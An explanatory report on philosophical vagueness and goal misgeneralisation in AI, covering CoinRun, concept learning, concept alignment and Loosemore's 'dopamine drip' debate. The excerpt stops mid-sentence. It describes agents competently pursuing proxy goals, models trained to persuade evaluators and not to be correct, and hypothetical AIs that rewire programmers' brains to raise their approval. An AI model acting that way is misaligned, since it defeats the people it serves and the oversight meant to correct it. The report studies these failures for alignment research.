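# Vague concepts in AI systems and the misgeneralisation of objectives

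## What is a vague concept, and what is goal misgeneralisation?

People tend to state what they want from an artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday words, asking it to avoid harm, respect consent or look after a patient's well-being. Nobody has an exact definition of these words, so developers mostly teach them by example, showing a system many labelled cases. This can fail in two different ways. The word may have a blurred boundary, so that in some cases nobody, including the developer, could say whether it applies. Philosophers call this vagueness and have argued about it since the fourth century BC. The examples may also fit a goal the developer never had in mind, which the system then pursues with full competence after training. Researchers named this failure goal misgeneralisation in 2022. Both matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.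 Whether a cure for one would also cure the other depends on what exactly each of them is.

### Borderline cases and the heap

A concept is vague if it has absolute borderline cases, which are cases that no possible method of inquiry could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. Her initial doubt does not make him an absolute borderline case, because another method might settle the question.

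The concept of harm has plenty of borderline cases. Breaking someone's arm harms them and bringing them a cup of tea does not, but a joke at a colleague's expense that leaves her uncomfortable for an afternoon is harder to classify. Someone could know everything about that afternoon, including what she felt at each moment and what she thought of it a week later, and still not know whether to call it harm. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote the first dictionary entry on such cases in 1902, attributed this uncertainty to the speaker's habits of language, which leave the question open.

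The borderline region seems to have blurred edges of its own, since it is just as hard to say where the doubtful cases begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and some think it is an illusion. The psychologist James Hampton and colleagues tested a version of it. If the clear cases of a category had a sharp edge, people should be more consistent in sorting clear cases from unclear ones than in sorting members from non-members. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) reports that people were exactly as inconsistent at both. With general-knowledge statements, however, people were more consistent when they had the option to separate clear answers from uncertain ones.

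Vagueness leads to a famous paradox, the sorites, from the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap; if some number of grains does not make a heap, one more grain will not change that; so a million grains do not make a heap. The Megarian philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for it. The same argument works for harm:

1. Locking a person in a room for one second does not harm them.
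2. If locking them in for $n$ seconds does not harm them, then neither does locking them in for $n+1$ seconds.
3. Therefore locking them in for ten years, which is about 315 million seconds, does not harm them.

If $\Phi(n)$ means "$n$ seconds of confinement is harmless", the premises are $\Phi(1)$ and $\forall n\,(\Phi(n) \rightarrow \Phi(n+1))$, and mathematical induction gives $\forall n\,\Phi(n)$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument can be built whenever the cases form a series along some relevant dimension, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word clearly applies at one end and clearly fails to apply at the other. The argument also works in reverse. If ten years of confinement is harmful, and taking away one second never makes a harmful period harmless, then a single second of confinement is harmful.

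The obvious reply, rejecting the second premise, implies in ordinary logic that for some $n$, $\Phi(n)$ holds and $\Phi(n+1)$ does not. A harmless confinement would then become harmful at one particular second, which hardly anybody believes.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and underspecification

In everyday speech "vague" covers several other troubles, and for an AI system that learns from examples the differences matter.

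A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Harm" arguably has two, a setback to someone's interests and a violation of their rights. A stranger who walks through your empty house without touching anything has violated your rights without setting back your interests. Whether he harmed you depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind, and she can settle the question by saying which. She can't settle a borderline case this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a speaker can declare that by "child" she meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, but she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

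Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, explains the contrast by how close the readings are to each other. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are close ways of making "tall" precise, whereas the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are unrelated. He classes vagueness as a special form of ambiguity with very many close readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) keeps the two apart because it does not count the ways of making a vague word precise as separate meanings, and this report follows that usage. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after a speaker has said that she means a setback to interests, she still has not said how small a setback counts.

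Vagueness also differs from ignorance of facts. People may not know for years whether a new sweetener is harmful, but they could find out with a long enough trial. Doubtful cases can also become decidable. Detectives once had no way to tell identical twins apart, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. If people call something vague too early, they stop looking for facts that could settle it.

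Underspecification has one meaning in linguistics and another in machine learning. In linguistics, a statement is underspecified if it leaves out a detail. If I report that a drug harmed one of my sisters, I have left out which sister, even though every word is clear. In machine learning, the training data can leave open which concept a model should learn. Suppose a developer labels ten thousand incidents as harmful or harmless, and in every harmful one somebody was injured and also complained. "Causes injury" and "causes complaints" then fit the labels equally well, but only the first applies when a surgeon's slip injures a patient under anaesthetic who never finds out. This can happen even if neither concept is vague and the developer could immediately say which one she meant.

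Philosophy has a similar puzzle. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "Same person" could mean "same body" or "same memories", and both rules fit everything speakers had ever said, because no one had swapped memories before. W. V. O. Quine suspected that such questions have no answer. His case differs from the surgeon's because he was talking about the whole past use of a language, whereas a set of labels is only a sample of what its author thinks. A developer may therefore have a definite intention that the data don't specify, or no intention if the new case is so strange that they have never had a view about it.

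### From definitions to degrees

Vagueness would be less of a problem if concepts were definitions, as the classical view holds, with conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Law aims for definitions of this kind. Hampton recalls sitting on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors to convict only if they were sure that the accused had possession of the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen. Each condition was necessary for guilt, and together they were sufficient.

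Most everyday words have no precise definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games share no defining feature, only overlapping resemblances. In the 1970s, Hampton interviewed people at length about eight category words. Only four had any features that could be necessary conditions, and people could not say which features those were. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that people disagree about whether doubtful cases belong to a category, and that the same person often answers differently when asked again later.

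One response is prototype theory, which holds that a person who has a concept carries a summary of what its members are typically like, and counts a new thing as a member if it is similar enough to the summary. In an early experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele picked two random patterns of nine dots as prototypes and distorted them to make training examples. They found that people could easily classify the prototypes although they had never seen them. For harm, the summary might include pain, injury, lasting loss and the victim's unwillingness. A stabbing has all of these features, but a tattoo has only some of them, because it involves pain and broken skin but the customer asked for it.

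In exemplar theories, the learner remembers individual cases, such as a punch, a poisoning and a fraud, and compares each new case with those rather than with a summary of the category. Hampton's review of laboratory studies suggests that some learners form and test rules, others memorise the examples and judge new cases by similarity, and some never learn the category.

Both accounts make similarity a matter of degree, which makes it easy to confuse typicality with graded membership. Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be, while graded membership is the degree to which the item belongs to the category. A stabbing is a more typical harm than a slow poisoning, but both are fully harms. Hampton found that the two scales can even run in opposite directions. People rate a whale as more typical of fish than its degree of membership would suggest, and a seahorse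 as less typical than its membership would suggest. Differences in typicality therefore do not show that a concept is vague. For example, some British citizens are more typical than others, but the law defines fairly exactly who is a citizen.

Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, from 1965, turns graded membership into mathematics. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set $A$ on a domain $X$, as Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, summarises the idea, has a membership function $f_A$ that gives every $x$ in $X$ a number between 0 and 1. In the case of the locked room, let $f(t)$ be the degree to which $t$ minutes of confinement counts as harm, and suppose that

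$$f(t) = 0 \text{ for } t \le 10, \qquad f(t) = \frac{t-10}{50} \text{ for } 10 < t < 60, \qquad f(t) = 1 \text{ for } t \ge 60.$$

Twenty minutes then counts as harm to degree 0.2, thirty-five minutes to degree 0.5, and fifty minutes to degree 0.8. "Harmless" applies to degree $1 - f(t)$.

These numbers dissolve the paradox. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise falls short of full truth by the drop from A to B. There are 3,000 seconds between ten minutes and an hour, and each lowers the truth of "harmless" by 1/3,000. Every step of the sorites is therefore true to degree 0.9997, which is why nobody wants to deny any of them, but the small drops add up until "harmless" is completely false at an hour.

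The numbers are hard to defend. Rosanna Keefe, whom Dinis quotes, asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. The function above also has sharp corners at ten and sixty minutes, so it replaces one unbelievable boundary with two. A smooth curve avoids the corners. Égré, following a proposal by the mathematician Émile Borel, supposes that the threshold for "tall" varies, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then about 0.16 at 175 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm. This explains where the numbers come from, but it makes them probabilities of passing a threshold instead of degrees of truth, and somebody still has to choose the centre and the spread.

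Fuzzy sets have more trouble when concepts combine. Under Zadeh's usual rule, the degree of membership in "A and B" is the smaller of the degrees for A and for B. People do not follow this rule. In one of Hampton's studies, 54% of participants agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. If the share of people who agree is a fair measure of degree, a lift belongs more to the combined concept than to "vehicle" alone, which the rule does not allow.

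### Three theories of what vagueness is

Degree theorists take the numbers literally: truth itself comes in amounts, and in the middle of the range "this is harm" is partly true.

Supervaluationists hold that truth has no degrees, but that some sentences are neither true nor false. They consider every admissible way of making "harm" precise, and call a sentence true only if it is true on all of them. "Thirty-five minutes is harm" is then neither true nor false. "Some second turns a harmless confinement into a harmful one" is true, because every way of drawing the line places it at some second, even though no particular second can truly be said to be the one. Critics find it strange that a statement of the form "there is a second such that" could be true without any true instance.

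The epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson did most to develop, is that a vague word has a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. On this view, the way speakers use the word fixes the boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. The theory preserves all of classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's proponents grant that it is intuitively implausible.

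An engineer can remain neutral among the three camps, which all agree that borderline cases exist and that further study will not resolve them. But they would interpret a score of 0.5 differently. One would take it to mean that the statement is half true, another that the admissible definitions disagree, and the third that the case is equally likely to fall on either side of a hidden line.

### Goal misgeneralisation and the coin

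In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of them. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is hard to know what the policy will do out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in training.

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a computer generates each level. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, they moved the coin to a random place that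 the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Call the intended objective, "get the coin", $R$. Call the proxy objective, "get to the right-hand end", $R'$. In every training level an agent earns the same by pursuing either. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, turn this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones, and let $\pi^R$ be a policy that collects as much of $R$ as possible. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is some reward function $R'$ such that

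$$\text{on } \mathcal{E}: \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ and also } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'}$$

$$\text{on } \mathcal{E}': \quad \pi \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ but still } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'}$$

The top line describes training, where the agent's behaviour is near-optimal for both the proxy and the objective its designers intended. The bottom line describes the new environments, where its behaviour is still near-optimal for the proxy but no longer for the intended objective.

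Read strictly, the formula is too broad. For any behaviour, one can invent a reward function that rewards it, so an agent that walks into a corner and stays there would count as competently pursuing the goal of standing in a corner. Armstrong and colleagues require in their text that the agent "continues to act capably", but the two lines of the formula do not include this condition. Other definitions do. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it came from a goal-seeker and if it came from an arbitrary unoptimised program. They speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the goal-seeker is the better explanation and the reward is low. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that a little further tuning would get the system to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Their definition covers any learning system, not only agents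 that learn from rewards, and it requires only that the system's behaviour fits a goal, not that the system represents or desires that goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when an agent can score near-optimally in training while pursuing a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the coin lies at the end. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, that the total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and that training stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that is best for the proxy in every level loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in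 each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at such a policy. With one displaced coin in a thousand levels, training to within 0.001 of the maximum therefore gives no assurance about which goal the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for the extreme case, where both objectives have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly somewhere else. The paper calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity, and this report calls it underspecification. Under this condition, a method that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training may return one that misgeneralises.

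Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with the effect of a badly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two, and gives as an example of misspecification an experiment in which flawed feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making them more often correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. In principle, one can tell the two apart by computing the reward that the bad behaviour would have received in training. An agent that runs past the coin receives no reward under $R$, so $R$ was correct. If the designers had rewarded distance travelled to the right, the same run would have received full reward, and the reward would have been misspecified.

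Goal misgeneralisation also has to be distinguished from loss of competence. A CoinRun agent that falls into the lava has also failed out of distribution, but its fall can't be attributed to any goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide faithfully and accumulated negative rewards, while an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. A competent system with the wrong goal can steer towards outcomes far worse than an incompetent one would cause by accident.

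### Which concept, and where its edge lies

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of unintended goals, and treat it as part of a broader question about how goals generalise. By this description, whether a behaviour counts as misgeneralisation depends on what the designers intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem. They call this misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems, since nothing in the training had favoured shape over colour.

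These examples do not involve vagueness. The gem was clearly yellow, the line was clearly a line, and CoinRun has no borderline coins. Making the proxy objective vague would not change the agent's behaviour either. If membership in "the right-hand end" rose smoothly from 0 in the middle of the level to 1 at the wall, the agent would still run past the coin, because a graded boundary around one concept carries no information about a rival concept that the agent has not learned.

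The two kinds of uncertainty can still produce the same number. Suppose a system scores both the locked room and the anaesthetised patient at 0.5 for harm. The room gets this score because being locked in for thirty-five minutes is a borderline case of a single vague concept. The patient's score is the average of two precise concepts, "causes injury", which gives 1, and "causes complaints", which gives 0, because the system has no reason to prefer either. The developer can resolve the patient's case by telling the system which concept she meant. That won't work for the room, because what she meant didn't include an exact cutoff, so she has to decide where to draw the line.

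## Why might fuzzy concepts keep an AI's objective from going wrong?

If a developer had to settle every doubtful case herself, she would never finish. Some researchers have hoped that she would not have to, because an AI with concepts like hers would apply them to new cases much as she does. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's values depend on concepts, such as well-being and rights, that nobody can define formally.
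2. The human brain forms these concepts by a fairly small set of mechanisms.
3. An AI that uses similar mechanisms could therefore learn similar concepts.
4. If designers state the AI's goals in those concepts, it will pursue what people mean by them.

Kaj Sotala argued for the first three steps in "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", a 2015 workshop paper. Sotala was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *New paper* includes the abstract. It is an empirical question whether brains use only a few mechanisms, and whether a machine that copied them would end up with human concepts. Critics have mostly attacked the last step.

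### Learning a concept that nobody can define

Sotala calls a concept fuzzy if it has no explicit formal definition. Such concepts usually have borderline cases too, but his argument depends only on the lack of a definition. When he presented the paper online in *My new paper*, a reader asked how anyone could specify a concept that cannot be defined. Sotala answered that defining a concept means listing necessary and sufficient criteria, whereas a designer can specify one by building a system that can learn it. Another reader had already compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it.

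*Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015) responds to the worry that a machine might learn the wrong thing from its training. It discusses an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who considered ordering an AI to stay inside a lead box. "This lead box" is hard to define rigorously, so they also considered teaching the rule by feedback, telling the AI which actions were good or bad. They feared that the AI would generalise differently from a child. Children learn to share partly because evolution disposed them to return favours, and an AI would lack that disposition.

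Sotala had two answers. One was that human concept learning may be simple enough to copy. The other was that there may be one best way to organise a given body of data for a given task, so that very different learners would arrive at similar concepts. He admitted to a reader that the second answer also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and digital computers, and that evolution brought the brain close to it. He thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally, and the second seemed to him to depend on the subject. People combine sight and touch in a nearly optimal way, but he did not expect the brain to represent abstract mathematics optimally, because mathematics is too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it. Rights are also a recent idea, so the argument may be weakest for some of the concepts that matter most.

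Sotala's evidence came from word embeddings, in which a program learns to represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. In programs trained on simple language tasks, such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, the direction from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", although the programs weren't explicitly trained to produce this pattern. When researchers added a system that placed pictures in the same space, it put pictures of cats near the word "cat" even though it hadn't trained on any cat pictures. Sotala raised the objection that these programs were bound to sort the world as humans do because they learned from human language. He replied that human feedback has the same hidden structure, because telling an AI which actions count as leaving the box implies a certain way of thinking about boxes.

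This only works for distinctions that show up in the feedback. If the labels fit both "causes injury" and "causes complaints", even a learner with human-like mechanisms has to use other knowledge to tell them apart, for instance that anaesthetised patients do not complain.

Sotala proposed borrowing a method from neuroscience to check whether an AI had learned the right concepts. Researchers train a classifier on brain scans of people looking at apples and bananas, then test whether it can tell from new scans which fruit a person is touching. If it does better than chance, seeing a banana and touching one have something in common in the brain. In 2011, Shinkareva and colleagues ran an experiment with words and drawings of tools and dwellings. They trained a classifier on the word responses of all participants but one, and in 8 of 12 cases it could reliably sort the remaining person's responses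 to pictures into the two categories. Sotala suggested looking for a similar mapping between a person's brain activity and an AI's internal states, and researchers have since compared human and machine concepts in several other ways.

Sotala listed four difficulties. Human thought depends on having a body, which most AI systems lack. Human cognition also contains leftovers of evolution that there would be no reason to reproduce in a machine. Concepts are social, so what counts as consent, for example, depends partly on customs that people keep revising. Finally, somebody has to find a way to compare human concepts with those of machines. Sotala called these "possible complications" in his draft abstract. A reader objected that he treated them as core problems in the paper itself, and he called them major challenges in the final abstract. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes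 a $20,000 project, with a literature review and experiments, to find out whether AI systems can learn concepts the way people do.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Economists usually describe a person's values as preferences, a function that takes the available options and returns a choice. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that this treats the person as a black box. In one test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. A model that infers preferences from choices would represent them as wanting fewer treats.

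Sotala's alternative draws on reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives in a state, while value is the total reward it can expect from that state onwards. Standing in a kitchen may bring no reward, but it has a high value if there is dinner in the oven. Sotala suggests that brains group situations by their value, and that human values are concepts for situations in which a person was rewarded before. The concept takes on a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to care about it for its own sake. As support he cites an agent from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it had similar internal representations of screens with similar value, even when they looked quite different.

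If this is right, understanding and caring are connected in people because the feeling is attached to the concept. But concepts formed around rewards would also miss any distinction the rewards miss. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall had the same value in every training level, so nothing in training would have led an agent that grouped situations by value to form separate concepts of the two. A human player already has a concept of coins from outside the game.

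Sotala best supports the usefulness of his definition with a legal example. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have let landowners sue over every flight. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala guesses that lawmakers could narrow the concept of ownership because the change took little from landowners and made air travel possible. An AI could not have made that judgement from the old rule alone, but it might have if it knew why people value owning land. Still, Congress was deciding a case that earlier speakers had never considered, rather than discovering how high property had always reached.

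An AI built on this theory would first find out what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own actions by the same map, so it must not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if doing so would go against her values. Sotala concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it leaves out research on less emotional kinds of moral reasoning.

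Having the map does not make an AI care about what it understands. A person's feeling moves her to act, but the map only records that she has the feeling, so the designers still have to make the AI act on that record. Sotala addressed this in 2015, in reply to a reader who brought up an AI that understands what people mean but does not care. He said he aimed to make an AI care by giving it a human-like understanding of the world and then grounding its goals in that understanding, an idea he called "not a complete solution".

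### Inferring concepts and values together

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) claims that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) had already formalised this claim.

They work with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers what reward she is pursuing. If $\zeta$ is her path and $R$ a possible reward function, Bayes' rule gives

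$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}.$$

To work out how likely a path is under a given reward, the observer has to assume something about how she sees the world. Standard methods assume that she plans with the true dynamics $T$, meaning the actual rules for which states follow from which actions. Rane and colleagues instead let her plan with a construal $\tilde T$, a simplified picture of those rules, and infer it together with the reward:

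$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde T)\;P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T),$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery's courtyard through an unlocked building, but she does not know it is open, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the building is open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

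Some made-up numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose Alice makes three trips. She goes to the bakery once, when it is within easy reach, and to the restaurant twice, when the bakery is behind a building with unlocked doors. Suppose also that people choose the option that looks best to them 95% of the time, and that the observer starts with no opinion. If he considers only rewards, "prefers the bakery" has a likelihood of $0.95 \times 0.05^2$ and "prefers fast food" has $0.05 \times 0.95^2$, so he ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer. If he also considers that Alice may not know about the doors, "prefers the bakery, doesn't know" fits all three trips and has a likelihood of $0.95^3$, so he ends up about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

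The observer can tell someone who prefers fast food from someone who prefers the bakery but doesn't know about the doors only because of the trip on which the bakery was in plain reach. On the other two trips, both would behave identically. Considering concepts as well as rewards gives the observer more hypotheses, but he still needs varied data to choose between them.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes whose blocks had openings called notches. Some simulated walkers used the notches, and others treated the whole block as an obstacle. In the hardest scenario, a walker who ignored notches reached her preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The method that inferred rewards alone concluded with high confidence that she preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred her preference correctly. The researchers also showed the same paths to 100 people. In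 the hardest scenario, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the rewards-only method's, though four data points are very few for such a comparison.

The paper also derives a limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring construals:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

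Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. The last term measures the worst disagreement between the true rules and the construal. Alice's door alone gives it the highest possible value, 2, because she would really walk through the door but in her construal she would not. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so no gap could exceed 20. The formula therefore allows a large error but doesn't show that one occurs. The evidence that one does occur comes from the mazes.

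Alice doesn't know a fact about a door, but her concepts are not vague. The researchers programmed the two possible construals by hand, which they say would clearly be insufficient in real settings. Their result does support learning a person's concepts before her values, as they propose, because a system that gets the concepts wrong can get the values wrong too. It does not show that a system that gets both right will care about her values. A shopkeeper who knows exactly how much Alice loves the bakery's pastries could use that knowledge either to give her one or to double the price.

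### Many weak constraints

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore made the much stronger claim that a really intelligent system could not go wrong in this way. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he discusses a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a related scenario, an AI trained to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by such means, and he finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

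He thinks the scenarios seem plausible only because the people describing them imagine one kind of machine, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements built from symbols with clear meanings, and gives each statement a degree of truth. Its goals are stored in the same format, and it tries to maximise a utility function that assigns a number to every state of the world. So if the statement that defines happiness is wrong, everything the machine does is wrong.

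His alternative is swarm relaxation. The system consists of many simple units, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Each is linked to others by weak constraints, which are preferences about how their states should fit together. The units keep adjusting until the constraints are satisfied as well as possible. People seem to read a smudged word this way. The visible strokes suggest certain letters, the letters suggest a word, and the word helps to settle the unclear letters. In such a system, "making people happy" would be linked to what people ask for and what they resist, to friendship, freedom, boredom and much else, rather than being one statement. A forced drip does not fit because it satisfies the link to pleasure but violates most of the others.

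Suppose that 25 constraints apply to the drip, and that each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong about it. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 1 in 2,700. If they all go wrong for the same reason, it is 1 in 5. The strength of Loosemore's argument therefore depends on whether the errors are independent, which is an empirical question. A system might use what people say to learn what they want, whether they are content and how they feel about their friends. A drug that changed what people say would then make all of these constraints wrong at once.

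Graded concepts matter to this argument because the protection comes from weighing many partial considerations instead of testing one condition. The blurred boundary does not provide the protection, because forcing people onto a drip is not a borderline case of making them happy.

### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore also argues that the nanny is incoherent. He says its defenders assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may have failed, even when its programmers tell it so. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its probabilities can be wrong, it has to cut searches short, and many of its abstract terms have no clear application in the world. Loosemore concludes that the machine could not tolerate the contradiction between this knowledge and its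 behaviour. It would redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, and so make itself safe even if it had been badly designed.

Critics answered that the nanny needs no such doctrine. A standard model of a goal-directed agent chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is its estimate of how likely each outcome $s$ is if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is how much it wants that outcome. Everything it learns, including what people mean by "happy" and how much they would hate the drip, goes into $P$. None of it changes $U$. Such a machine can doubt all its beliefs and agree that its programmers made a mistake when they wrote $U$. It would still prefer the drip, because it ranks outcomes by the $U$ that it has and not by the one they meant to write. It also has no reason to redesign itself, since by that ranking a new goal would only make things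 worse. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the machine already aims at what its programmers intended, and that is the very thing in dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, considered adding code that checks the AI's plans with its programmers. He thought it a good idea but worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do that before asking their permission. His objection holds if the check is a fixed rule that the AI must ask before it acts, but it fails if the programmers' approval is a quantity that the AI tries to increase, because rewiring their brains is one way to do so.

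Loosemore has a better reply, which is to reject the separate $U$. A swarm relaxation system's goals would run on the same mechanisms as the rest of its thinking, so what it learned about happiness would also affect what it aimed at. Separating the goals from this knowledge would take extra effort and make the system less capable, and in his view nobody who builds real systems would do it. He adds that no logical AI has come close to human intelligence, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm relaxation systems.

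Those seven billion include people who understand what harm is and cause it anyway. How future developers will design goals is also an empirical question, and Loosemore was partly right about it. Today's language models have no hand-written list of goals, and one training method, constitutional AI, uses a model's own reading of written principles to improve its answers. But keeping goals and concepts in the same network does not determine which concept the goal attaches to. The CoinRun agent had no separate utility function either. It learned to see and to act in a single course of training, and it still ran past the coin. Loosemore could fairly say that the agent knew far too little about coins to be a counterexample to his argument.

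### Understanding before goals

Language models know far more than earlier AI systems, and this reopened the argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarises the dispute that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. One side recalled an old story in which a genie, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. They argued that MIRI's researchers should have become less worried, because language models turned out to grasp quite easily what such a request means. The researchers answered that their argument had always been about getting an AI to care about human values. Yudkowsky later added a note to the story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that it concerns the complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI must want and not for what it can understand.

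Some people who accept this distinction still find it encouraging. If a model can reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones, developers can use its judgement as a training target instead of having to write down what they value. That will only help if the judgement stays accurate when another system is heavily optimised to score well on it.

Writers who feared the indifferent genie assumed that programmers would have to fix a machine's goals before it could understand them, and that its later understanding would come too late. Developers of language models now work in a different order. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of human writing, and shape its behaviour afterwards. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models therefore have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". The essay grants that a system can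 know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but a developer can now at least train a model towards a concept it already has. Only experiments can show whether this training makes the model honest or teaches it to give answers that look honest to the people grading them.

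## How do neural networks represent a concept without a sharp boundary?

To train a model towards a concept it already has, a developer needs to know how the model represents that concept. A neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, and a concept corresponds to a direction or a region in the space of possible lists rather than to a definition. An input can lie further along a direction or deeper inside a region, so nearly every concept a network learns applies by degrees, including concepts that nobody would call vague.

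### From a position to a score

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants called biases, and applies a simple function to each result, often the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. A layer's output is the input's hidden state, or embedding. Like the word embeddings that Sotala used as evidence, it is a point in a space with many dimensions, but it can represent a whole image or sentence.

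The last layer scores the concept by measuring how far the embedding $h$ lies along a learned direction $w$:

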